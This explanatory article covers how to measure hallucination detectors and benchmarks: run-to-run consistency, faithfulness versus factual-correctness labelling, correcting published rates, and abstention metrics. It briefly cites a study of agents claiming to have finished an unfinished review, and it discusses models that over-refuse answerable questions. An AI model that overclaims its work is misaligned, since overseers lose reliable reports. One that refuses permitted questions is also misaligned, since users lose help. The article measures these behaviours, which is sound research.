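For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but the charity describes clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

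Asking questions daily for ten weeks comes closer to what the public experiences than running 20 trials in an afternoon, but it mixes together several causes of variation in the answers. The provider may update the model, the search results may change, or a government may change a rule and with it the correct answer. A chatbot that repeats its old answer after a rule change is consistent but wrong. Full Fact also counts a chatbot as inconsistent if it gives materially different answers to different wordings of a question, which Rabanser and colleagues would treat as a lack of robustness.

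### Verdicts that change between runs

Thinkingbox and SWE Atlas tested agents and Full Fact tested chatbots, so none of these results measures a hallucination detector. An agent may also have more chances to go wrong than a detector. Claude Opus 5 made about ten tool calls per task on Thinkingbox, whereas some detectors check a claim with one search and one verdict. The argument about averages holds for any repeated test, but the gap between pass rate and pass^k may be a different size for detectors.

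The most direct measure of a detector's consistency is the share of claims whose verdict changes at least once across the runs. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of language models as fact-checkers, uses the complement, the share of claims that get the same verdict in all three runs. A company can calculate either figure on live traffic because neither requires human labels. However, these figures don't measure accuracy, since a detector that flags nothing never changes its verdict.

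The share of changed verdicts grows with the number of runs. For the erratic detector, it is 18% after two runs, 41% after five and 65% after ten. A fairer basis for comparison is the chance that two runs disagree. If *f* of *n* runs flag a claim, that chance is

2*f*(*n* − *f*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

A claim flagged in four of five runs gives 0.40, because four of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree.

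Most direct measurements are of language models judging something other than single factual claims. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the better of two answers to each of 50 prompts, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature 0. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge eight times whether an agent that left a review unfinished had admitted it, not mentioned it or claimed to have finished. Luna, a language-model judge in the study that tested Jev, graded the same set of answers twice.

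| Judge | Runs per case | Cases with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 69 of 774 (9%) |
| Luna | 2 | 11 of 82 (13%) |

Gemini looks less stable than Luna here only because it was run ten times, which gave its results more chances to differ. On average, two Gemini runs disagreed on 6.4% of prompts, about half of Luna's 13%. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports a similar range for leading models, with 2–9% of repeated verdicts differing from the original.

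The Claude result is the best evidence that repetition may add little. A single verdict matched the majority of eight verdicts 97.7% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over the fine distinction between keeping quiet and making a false claim. A developer with a judge like this could reasonably run it once and repeat only a sample to check that it is stable.

Averages vary even less, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gemini preferred the same model overall in all ten runs. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested security scanners for the add-ons, or "skills", that AI agents install, and ran each scanner three times. The standard deviation of F1 was at most 0.02 in 23 of 28 settings, yet two of the scanners often changed their verdicts on individual add-ons. Someone choosing between scanners can learn enough from F1 in one run, but a developer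 whose add-on a scanner blocks in one run and approves in the next needs to know how often verdicts change.

The clearest evidence from an actual hallucination detector is much less reassuring. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* ran four versions of a detector three times each, and a later audit confirmed 59 hallucinations. A single run caught between 36% and 41% of them on average, depending on the version. All three runs together caught between 71% and 80%, but only 8–10% were caught every time. The results for the simplest version can be compared with both extremes, using its average of 21 catches per run:

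| Runs that caught the hallucination | Observed | Expected if all 59 were equally likely to be caught | Expected if each run caught the same ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 16 | 38 |
| One | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| Two | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| Three | 5 | 3 | 21 |

This detector behaved almost like the erratic one, in that its chance of catching a hallucination was nearly the same for every one. The audit somewhat exaggerates the similarity because it covered only questions that the detector had flagged. The 59 hallucinations therefore exclude any on other questions that every run missed, and adding those would lower the recall and make the chances vary more. Either way, only five of the 42 hallucinations this version caught were caught in all three runs. A developer who ran it once and tried to fix the misses would mostly be responding to chance.

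The cardiology paper recommends combining the flags from three runs because this nearly doubles recall for three times the computation. However, combining runs also adds false flags. If the erratic handbook detector flagged a claim whenever any of three runs did, it would catch practically all 50 false claims but also flag about 257 sound ones, up from 95. Precision would fall from 32% to 16%. A developer therefore needs repeated results for the sound claims too before adopting the combined rule.

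## When a flagged claim is really an error

Repeated runs show how often a detector's verdicts change, but not which verdict is right. To count false positives, someone first has to decide which claims are sound, and that depends on the standard they use.

The people who checked the 1,000 handbook claims knew the company, so they judged whether each claim was true, but the detector had only the documents. Suppose 40 of its 95 false flags are on claims that are true but appear in no document, such as "the head office is in Paris". If the developer wants an assistant that sticks to the documents, those 40 flags are correct.

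| | Standard: factual correctness | Standard: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated claims** | 50 | 90 |
| **Correct flags** | 45 | 85 |
| **False flags** | 95 | 55 |
| **Recall** | 90% | 94% |
| **Precision** | 32% | 61% |
| **False-positive rate** | 10% | 6% |

The detector and its 140 flags are the same in both columns.

### Seven judges and 900 answers

Many benchmarks, such as OpenHalDet, use software to label each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested whether these labels measure factual correctness or only agreement with the reference.

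Under the faithfulness standard, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference doesn't support. Under the factual-correctness standard, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference or gives a false specific detail, such as a name or date. For a question about which city the River Yarra flows through, the reference is "Melbourne". The answer "Sydney" would fail both standards. One model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the state of Victoria. That is true, but the one-word reference doesn't support the part about Victoria, so the answer fails only the faithfulness standard.

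The team drew 300 questions from three public sets and had Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B answer each one. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, starting from the reference and consulting outside sources when it wasn't enough to decide. By these labels, 401 answers contained a hallucination and 499 did not. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 of them, or 90%.

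Two labellers can agree often by chance, especially when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random but at the same rates. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the handbook test, a detector that flags nothing agrees with the human labels on 95% of claims, but *p*ₑ is also 95%, so κ is 0. The detector that flags 14% of claims agrees on only 90%, but its *p*ₑ is 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.824, so its κ is 0.43. The two people in the study had a κ of 0.81.

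Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models judge every answer under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and forbids outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt explains that a detail missing from the reference is not thereby a hallucination, and asks only for contradictions and false specifics. These are the totals over all 900 answers, taking the human labels as correct:

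| Judge | False positives, faithfulness prompt | Missed hallucinations, faithfulness prompt | False positives, factual prompt | Missed hallucinations, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
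| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

Changing the prompt made the most difference when GPT-5.4 judged Mistral's 300 answers, of which 147 were sound. With the faithfulness prompt, it wrongly flagged 144 sound answers (a 98% false-positive rate) and missed no hallucinations, for a κ of 0.02. With the factual prompt, it wrongly flagged 40 (27%) and missed 17 hallucinations, for a κ of 0.62.

Every judge missed more hallucinations with the factual prompt. Llama 3 8B missed 260 of 401, so for this judge the new prompt mostly replaced false positives with misses. GPT-5.4 did better, with 305 fewer false positives and 43 more misses. But if a miss counts nine times as much as a false positive, as in the handbook example, switching GPT-5.4 to the factual prompt would make the results slightly worse on these answers, because 45% of them are hallucinations. If only 5% were, the switch would clearly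 make the results better.

The two strongest judges are at opposite extremes under the faithfulness prompt, with 381 false positives for GPT-5.4 and 84 for Claude Opus 4.7. This doesn't establish that Claude is the better judge, because GPT-5.4 may have followed the instruction literally, in which case many of its flags are right by the prompt's standard. The team collected no human labels for faithfulness, so we don't know how many. Claude seems to have applied something close to factual correctness under both prompts. Developers therefore need to check, on labelled examples, that a judge applies the standard they ask for.

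The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, the team ran GPT-5-mini with a short and a long version of each prompt. For faithfulness, κ was 0.41 with the short prompt and 0.31 with the long one. For factual correctness, it was 0.71 and 0.74, so the standard mattered far more than the length. The short factual prompt's key line is "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true."

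### True details that the reference leaves out

If the faithfulness prompt penalises correct extra detail, deleting that detail should remove the false positives. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both people had labelled sound and had another model cut each one down to its core, using only deletions. Human auditors rejected two of the shortened answers. The other 138 went from an average of 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, wrongly flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and four went the other way. Extra detail therefore explains more than half of the false positives on the full answers, but it isn't the only cause, since GPT-5-mini also flagged 32 of the shortened answers.

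An entailment model doesn't take a prompt that could explain the standard. The team gave one with 11 billion parameters the reference as the first text and the answer as the second, and flagged every answer with an entailment probability below 0.5. Of its 474 errors, 468 were false positives, and the share was above 98% for each of the three answering models. The best threshold in hindsight was 0.01, which still gave 187 false positives and missed 120 hallucinations. Lowering the threshold reduces how much support an answer needs to avoid being flagged, but a true claim and a false claim that are both missing from the reference can still get the same score.

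ROUGE-L, which measures the word sequences that two texts share, mostly made the opposite error. With thresholds chosen on separate answers, it missed 195 hallucinations and produced 63 false positives. Several teams have tested their detectors against ROUGE-L labels, so some of the "false positives" in those tests may be real hallucinations that ROUGE-L missed.

These results come from short references and whole answers, and a length limit cut off 258 of the answers. The problem could be larger for the long answers that claim-level detectors handle. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

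### When faithfulness is the right standard

Faithfulness is a poor standard for general questions with short reference answers, because an answer like "Melbourne" can't include everything that is true about the River Yarra. It suits summaries and document-based assistants, and Valjakka and colleagues don't object to it there. If the handbook assistant mentions a 20% gym discount that appears in no document, a flag is right even if the discount exists, because staff can't check the claim and the model may have guessed. The flag on the Paris claim is useful too, because it could lead someone to update the handbook.

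When a detector flags a true claim that the documents don't support, users should see a warning that the claim is unsupported, because a warning that it is false would be wrong. The people who label test claims for the developer can record both whether each claim is true and whether the documents support it. This takes more work, but it lets readers calculate the false-positive rate under either standard.

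### An audit of 606 flags

A detector can misapply the chosen standard. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without looking anything up, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the general medical claims against passages from four European guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 flags from the first round of checking, and a practising physician confirmed the ones they classed as hallucinations.

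| Finding of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guidelines don't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

The researchers count only the first row as hallucinations. By that count, precision was between 44.7% and 50.6%, depending on how the system searched the guidelines, so even in the best version about half the flags were not hallucinations. Treating every flag as a hallucination would roughly double the number counted.

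Whether the flags in the last two rows are mistakes is debatable. A doctor who needs the current edition would want flags on the 37 claims that follow a different edition, and counting those flags as correct raises overall precision from 47% to 53%. A strict faithfulness standard would also count flags on the 50 claims that rest on another source as correct, which raises precision to 61%. The remaining 39% of flags are mistakes under any of these standards.

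Precision also depends on whether the audit counts flags or distinct claims. With four search methods and three runs of each, one claim could get several flags. The 606 flags concern 160 distinct claims, and 59 of those, or 37%, are hallucinations. The share is higher among flags because hallucinations got more flags on average than other flagged claims.

Checking the flags with a second model helped but couldn't replace the audit. Given the same passages, GPT-5.4 upheld 82% of the flags on real hallucinations but also 48% of those on claims that agreed with the guidelines. Keeping only the flags on which both models agreed would raise precision from 47% to 61% but lose 50 of the 284 correct flags. Across these flags and 300 claims that the first model had passed, agreement between the two models was κ = 0.51. The audit relied on a single physician, so the study can't measure how often a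 second one would have disagreed.

In this system a false positive could also create a hallucination, because a model rewrote every flagged claim. The detector flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and rewriting made 15 of them wrong. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors among the claims still flagged in the final answers.

### Correcting a published hallucination rate

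Developers who use a detector to measure an answering model often publish the share of claims it flags as the model's hallucination rate. If the true rate is π, the detector flags a share

*f* = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 14% of claims when only 5% are false. If the flagged share is published as the error rate, it is almost three times the true rate. It also understates improvements. If a new answering model cuts its errors from 5% of claims to 1%, the flagged share falls only from 14% to 10.8%, so an 80% reduction in errors looks like a 23% reduction.

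The equation can be solved for π. Subtracting FPR from both sides gives *f* − FPR = π × (recall − FPR), and therefore

π = (*f* − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

For the handbook assistant, this is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction needs estimates of recall and the false-positive rate from claims that people have labelled by the standard the published rate is meant to reflect. Recall must be higher than the false-positive rate, because otherwise a flag is no evidence of a hallucination. When hallucinations are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the detector flags 14% of claims and its false-positive rate is 12%, the corrected rate is 2.6%. If the false-positive rate is 8%, the corrected rate is 7.3%. A false-positive estimate above 14% would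 make the corrected rate negative.

The error rates must also come from similar text. The results of Valjakka and colleagues give these hallucination rates for their three answering models:

| Source of the labels | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |

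A judge's error rates need to be measured on a separate labelled sample for each answering model, because they can differ widely between models. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 had a false-positive rate of 12% on Llama's answers, 9% on Gemma's and 27% on Mistral's. If a developer used GPT-5.4's recall and false-positive rate on Llama's answers to correct the estimate for Mistral, the estimate would move from 58.7% to 59.6%, further from the human figure of 51.0%.

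A developer who can label new claims has another option, which is to check a sample of the flagged claims and a sample of the passed ones:

π = *f* × precision + (1 − *f*) × share of passed claims that are hallucinations

This calculation doesn't require recall or the false-positive rate to carry over from an earlier test. In the cardiology study, the detector flagged 606 of about 14,900 claims, or 4.1%, and 47% of those flags were right. The physician also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. The formula then gives a hallucination rate of about 5%.

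The raw figure of 4.1% was close to the corrected one, even though most of the flags were wrong, because the number of missed hallucinations roughly equaled the number of false flags. The corrected figure is very uncertain because the sample was small. The 95% interval for errors among accepted claims runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, which puts the overall rate between 2.6% and 8.3%.

### Splitting the same text into more claims

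All these rates change if the detector divides the text differently. In the sentence "Staff get 30 days of leave, which they book through the portal by March", only the number is wrong. Counted as a single claim, the sentence has a hallucination rate of 100%. If the detector splits it into three claims, about the number of days, the portal and the deadline, the rate is 33%. A finer splitter might add three true claims, "the company has staff", "staff get leave" and "the company has a portal", which would lower the rate to 17%.

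Suppose a finer splitter adds 1,000 claims of this sort to the handbook test, all of them correct. The effect on the detector's scores depends on how many of the new claims it flags.

| | Original split | Finer split, 10% of new claims flagged | Finer split, no new claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Prevalence** | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| **False flags** | 95 | 195 | 95 |
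| **False-positive rate** | 10% | 10% | 4.9% |
| **Precision** | 32% | 19% | 32% |

If the detector flags the new claims as often as the old ones, its false-positive rate stays at 10% but users see twice as many false flags. An average answer now has 39 sound claims instead of 19, so the chance of at least one false flag rises from 86% to 98% if the errors are independent. The detector is more likely to pass all the new claims when they are as trivial as "the company has staff". In that case its false-positive rate halves, although users see the same flags as before.

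Overlapping claims can also cause one correct or mistaken judgment to be counted several times. If a splitter includes the incorrect figure of 30 days of leave in three claims, a detector that catches the error gets credit for three hallucinations. If the figure had been right, one mistake by the detector could have produced three false positives.

Valjakka and colleagues point out that splitting answers into smaller claims doesn't settle which standard to use. If the River Yarra answer were split in two, a faithfulness detector would pass the claim about Melbourne but still flag the claim about Victoria, even though it is true.

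A developer can compare detectors fairly by giving them all the same stored list of claims, as the cardiology study did with its four search methods. The number of false flags per answer is also worth publishing, because adding trivial claims can't lower it. In the original handbook test, it was 1.9.

### Mistakes in the labels

Human annotators also mislabel claims. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents of up to about 94,000 characters. The team trained 18 annotators to label every sentence for faithfulness. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. The team therefore collected up to six labels per item.

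That level of accuracy would be too low for a test in which hallucinations are rare. If one person labelled the handbook claims and was right 77% of the time on both true and false claims, they would mark about 218 of the 950 true claims as false, more than four times the number of real errors. TRIVIA+ also counts an answer as unfaithful if any sentence in it is unfaithful, so one wrong sentence label can change the label of the whole answer.

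Chen and colleagues measured the effect of bad labels by scoring the same detectors against careful human labels and against several flawed sets. A language-model judge produced one flawed set, which matched the careful labels 75% of the time. For another, they flipped 15% of the careful labels at random. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | Careful human labels | Labels from a language-model judge | Random flips |
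|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Judge shown three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The judges in the second and third rows use extended versions of the prompt that produced the flawed labels, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When such a judge flags a sound answer that is also mislabelled as a hallucination, the test counts a true positive, so a detector with a real F1 of 0.69 can score 0.93. Random labelling mistakes don't match the detector's own, so they lower its score. The team also made two flawed sets from the labels of annotators who had disagreed with the final decision, and these changed F1 by less than 0.06. A developer who must label with a language model should at least choose a different model from the detector's and check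 a sample by hand.

Flawed labels did less damage in training. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of mistake. According to the paper's introduction, realistic mistakes are significantly more harmful than random ones, but randomly flipped labels gave the lowest of these scores.

### Error rates for different kinds of claim

A single false-positive rate can also hide large differences between kinds of claim. The detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* looks for unsupported quantities in summaries of financial texts. It uses separate rules for currency amounts such as "USD 1.3 billion", bare quantities such as "3.3 billion", and implied claims such as "maintained stable debt levels". Two people labelled a sample of summaries for each kind of claim.

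| Kind of claim | False-positive rate | Hallucinations missed | κ between the two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency amounts | 13.0% (7 of 54) | 1.1% (1 of 88) | 0.88 |
| Bare quantities | 3.8% (2 of 53) | 46.6% (34 of 73) | 0.66 |
| Implied claims | 12.0% (9 of 75) | 45.7% (16 of 35) | 0.45 |

These rates are for whole summaries, so a summary with several unsupported amounts counts once. Pooling the three kinds would give a false-positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 26%, which would obscure that the detector finds almost every invented currency amount but only about half of the other inventions. The pooled rates would also change with the mix of claims, even if the detector handled each kind as before.

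The false positives were also concentrated in one answering model's summaries. Eight of the nine false positives on implied claims were in summaries by the original Mistral 7B, which had faithfully paraphrased statements in the source, for example that margins "remained stable". The detector checks support by matching words, so it can miss support that a person would recognise. Over the full test of 240 summaries, it reported unsupported implied claims in 17.9% of the original model's summaries, almost five times the 3.8% for a version trained on financial text. The researchers inspected a sample of the original model's flagged summaries and concluded that its true rate was near zero, so the detector's errors had made the more faithful model look worse.

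The error rates in the table leave out summaries that the two people disagreed on. There were 8 of these for currency amounts, 24 for bare quantities and 40 for implied claims, where they make up more than a quarter of the sample. Because people found these summaries hard to judge, the detector probably does worse on them than on the rest. They can't count towards either error rate until someone decides the correct label, but a developer can publish how many there were.

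## Whether a low hallucination rate shows judgement or frequent refusal

Even if every label is right, an answering model's low hallucination rate is ambiguous. The model may recognise the questions it would get wrong and decline only those. Or it may decline so many questions, including ones it could answer, that it has few chances to make a mistake.

### How AA-Omniscience defines its hallucination rate

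Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge with 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the version from October 2026. The design comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who had models answer from memory and told them to answer only if they were confident. A grading model sorts the replies into right answers (*c*), wrong answers (*i*), partly right answers (*p*) and abstentions (*a*). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, and "25" is partly right because it isn't precise enough. The benchmark has three main measures:

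accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *p* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *i* + *p* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*i* + *p* + *a*)

The net score charges one point for each wrong answer, while an abstention costs nothing. The hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

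| | Knowledgeable model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 80 | 20 |
| **Wrong answers** | 10 | 8 |
| **Abstentions** | 10 | 72 |
| **Net score** | 70 | 12 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 50% | 10% |
| **Share of given answers that are wrong** | 11% | 29% |

The cautious model's hallucination rate is a fifth of the other model's, but it gives only two fewer wrong answers, and users have more reason to doubt the answers it does give. If the cautious model learned the answers to 60 of the questions it declined, it would have 80 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 12 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 10% to 40%, even though it had made no new mistakes.

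The definition is useful to someone asking about an obscure drug interaction, who wants to know whether a model will admit ignorance, because accuracy doesn't measure that. But the 50% and the 10% come from different sets of questions. The 20 questions the knowledgeable model fails are probably harder than most of the 80 the cautious model fails, and more likely to have a convincing wrong answer. It would be fairer to compare the models only on questions that neither answers correctly.

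### What the current table shows

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the table with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between these figures means that about 12% of its replies are wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of replies that aren't right, is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Among the answers that are fully right or wrong, about 13% are wrong.

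That estimate may not describe Fable 5.2 alone, because Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, 9% of the benchmark's questions went to another model.

At the other end, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes one of them as hallucinating "4.2% of the time", but the share of questions it gets wrong is smaller. Voss also gives its accuracy as at least 45%, so at most 55% of its replies are not correct. Wrong answers make up 4.2% of those, or at most 2.3% of all replies. Its net score is below the top three, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore combines a low hallucination rate with a good deal of knowledge.

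LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the next-lowest rate, 8%. That rate is compatible with very different levels of reliability. If the model gets 50% of the questions right, 7% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it gets 10% right, 42% are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists a model with a billion parameters as having the lowest rate, 1%, on the older version of the benchmark, whose scores aren't comparable.

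Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* gives fuller results on the older version for two models in the same family as LFM3-1.7B. The counts below follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Per 100 questions | LFM2-8B | LFM2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answers** | 7 | 9 |
| **Wrong answers** | 86 | 33 |
| **Partly right answers and abstentions** | 7 | 58 |
| **Hallucination rate** | 93% | 37% |

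Nearly all the improvement comes from declining questions. A random 42% of the older model's answers would include about three right ones, but the newer model got nine right. It was therefore probably better than chance at declining questions it would have got wrong, unless it also learned a lot of new facts. Even so, four in five of its answers are wrong, and its net score of −25 is worse than the zero it would get for declining everything.

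A better model can also have a higher hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points in net score over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose 14 points, to 50%. If Opus 4.8 got half the questions right, Opus 5 gave about nine more right answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions. Most users would accept that trade, but the 14-point rise alone looks like a serious decline.

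The same problem affects the company's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis weights accuracy at 10% in its Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions scores 10.04 index points from these two measures. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60% and its score falls to 10.00. The drop is tiny, but an additional correct answer shouldn't lower a model's score.

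### Abstention and over-abstention

None of these measures checks whether a model declines the right questions. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use two rates that do:

abstention rate = unanswerable questions declined / all unanswerable questions

over-abstention rate = answerable questions declined / all answerable questions

One test uses pairs of questions that differ in one detail. "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" has an answer, but the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, an invented title, doesn't. A model with good judgement declines only the question about the invented novel. A model that refuses everything declines 100% of both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, and one that declines 30% of questions at random declines about 30% of each. The gap between the two rates shows how well a model tells the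 questions apart, much as the gap between recall and the false-positive rate does for a detector.

AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers many types of unanswerable question. According to Itai and colleagues, it measures over-abstention through precision and F1 instead of a separate rate. Precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. F1 can favour blanket refusal. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67. A far more useful model, which declines half of the unanswerable questions and only 5% of the answerable ones, has an F1 of 0.65.

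Itai and colleagues also show why making a model more cautious can have side effects. They ran a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 64 pairs of questions and computed the average difference between its internal states on the unanswerable and answerable versions. They added a multiple of this difference to the model's internal states while it answered new questions. Doing this at some middle layers made the model decline more questions about invented things, but at some layers the model also declined more questions about real ones. A difference computed from one kind of refusal, such as refusing harmful requests, also affected other kinds. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might therefore make it decline harmless factual questions too, although an experiment that edits internal states can't establish how often training does this.

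### Removing the right answer

A paired test can also keep the question the same and change the available answers. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each had the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight models answered both versions three times.

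The models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions when the right answer was present. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The table shows five of the eight models. Figures in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores.

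| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed | Wrong share of given answers, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 41% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 42% |

A model can't notice that the right answer is missing if it never knew that answer. This explains part of why abstention rose so little when the right answer was removed, but probably not most of it. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol picked the right answer about 58% of the time when it was present. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know, it knew about 43% of the answers and could have rejected all the remaining options on those questions, but its abstention rate rose by less than 2 points.

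Lack of knowledge also affects how to interpret the 63%. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is present, but a model that doesn't know the answer is arguably right to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained most often, and about 92% of the answers it did give were right, so it seems to have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on almost half the questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash on only 6%, yet Sonnet's answers were no more accurate than Gemini's, though Sonnet may know less about the Arctic.

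Astra showed good judgement, but it still chose a wrong option on 26% of questions when the right answer was removed. Models may treat a multiple-choice question as an instruction to pick the best available option, so this result might not apply to questions without options. Language models wrote and checked the questions, with no review by Arctic scientists. If any option marked wrong is actually true, it would make the models look worse than they are.

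The study's combined scores have the weakness described above for F1. A system that always chose "I abstain" would be correct on half of the items, because half have no right answer among the options. It would be correct more often than seven of the eight models, and its F1 would be 0.67, compared with 0.62 for Astra, the highest-scoring model. Anyone using such a test should publish the abstention rates for the two versions separately.

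A developer can use the same method on a detector that may return "no verdict". For the handbook assistant, the developer would check the claim "staff get 25 days of leave" against the full documents, then delete every passage about leave and check the claim again. The detector should report support the first time, and the second time it should either return no verdict or flag the claim as unsupported. If it still reports support, it isn't relying on the documents.

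### The same alignment with half the hallucinations

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for short descriptions of people, places, works and other subjects drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, along with three specific details about each subject. Software sorted each reply as an abstention, a hallucination, or an "aligned" description, meaning one that resembled the subject's Wikipedia description closely enough. It then checked the details in the aligned replies.

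Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave aligned descriptions on 38.8% of questions. Llama abstained on 31.2% and hallucinated on 30.0%, whereas Gemma abstained on 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. Excluding abstentions, the hallucination rates were 43.6% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma. The two models also did about equally well on the details. Llama's overall accuracy score was 9 points higher, but the benchmark gives a third of the marks for an abstention. Without that credit, both models score between 18% and 19%.

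So Llama's abstentions seem to have replaced hallucinations and almost no right answers. Good judgement would produce this result, but comparing two different models can't prove it. Llama would also have 38.8% aligned if it knew enough to describe 56% of the subjects and declined 31% of questions at random.

Other models in the study show that frequent abstention and reliable answers don't always go together:

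| Model | Abstained | Hallucination rate, excluding abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% |
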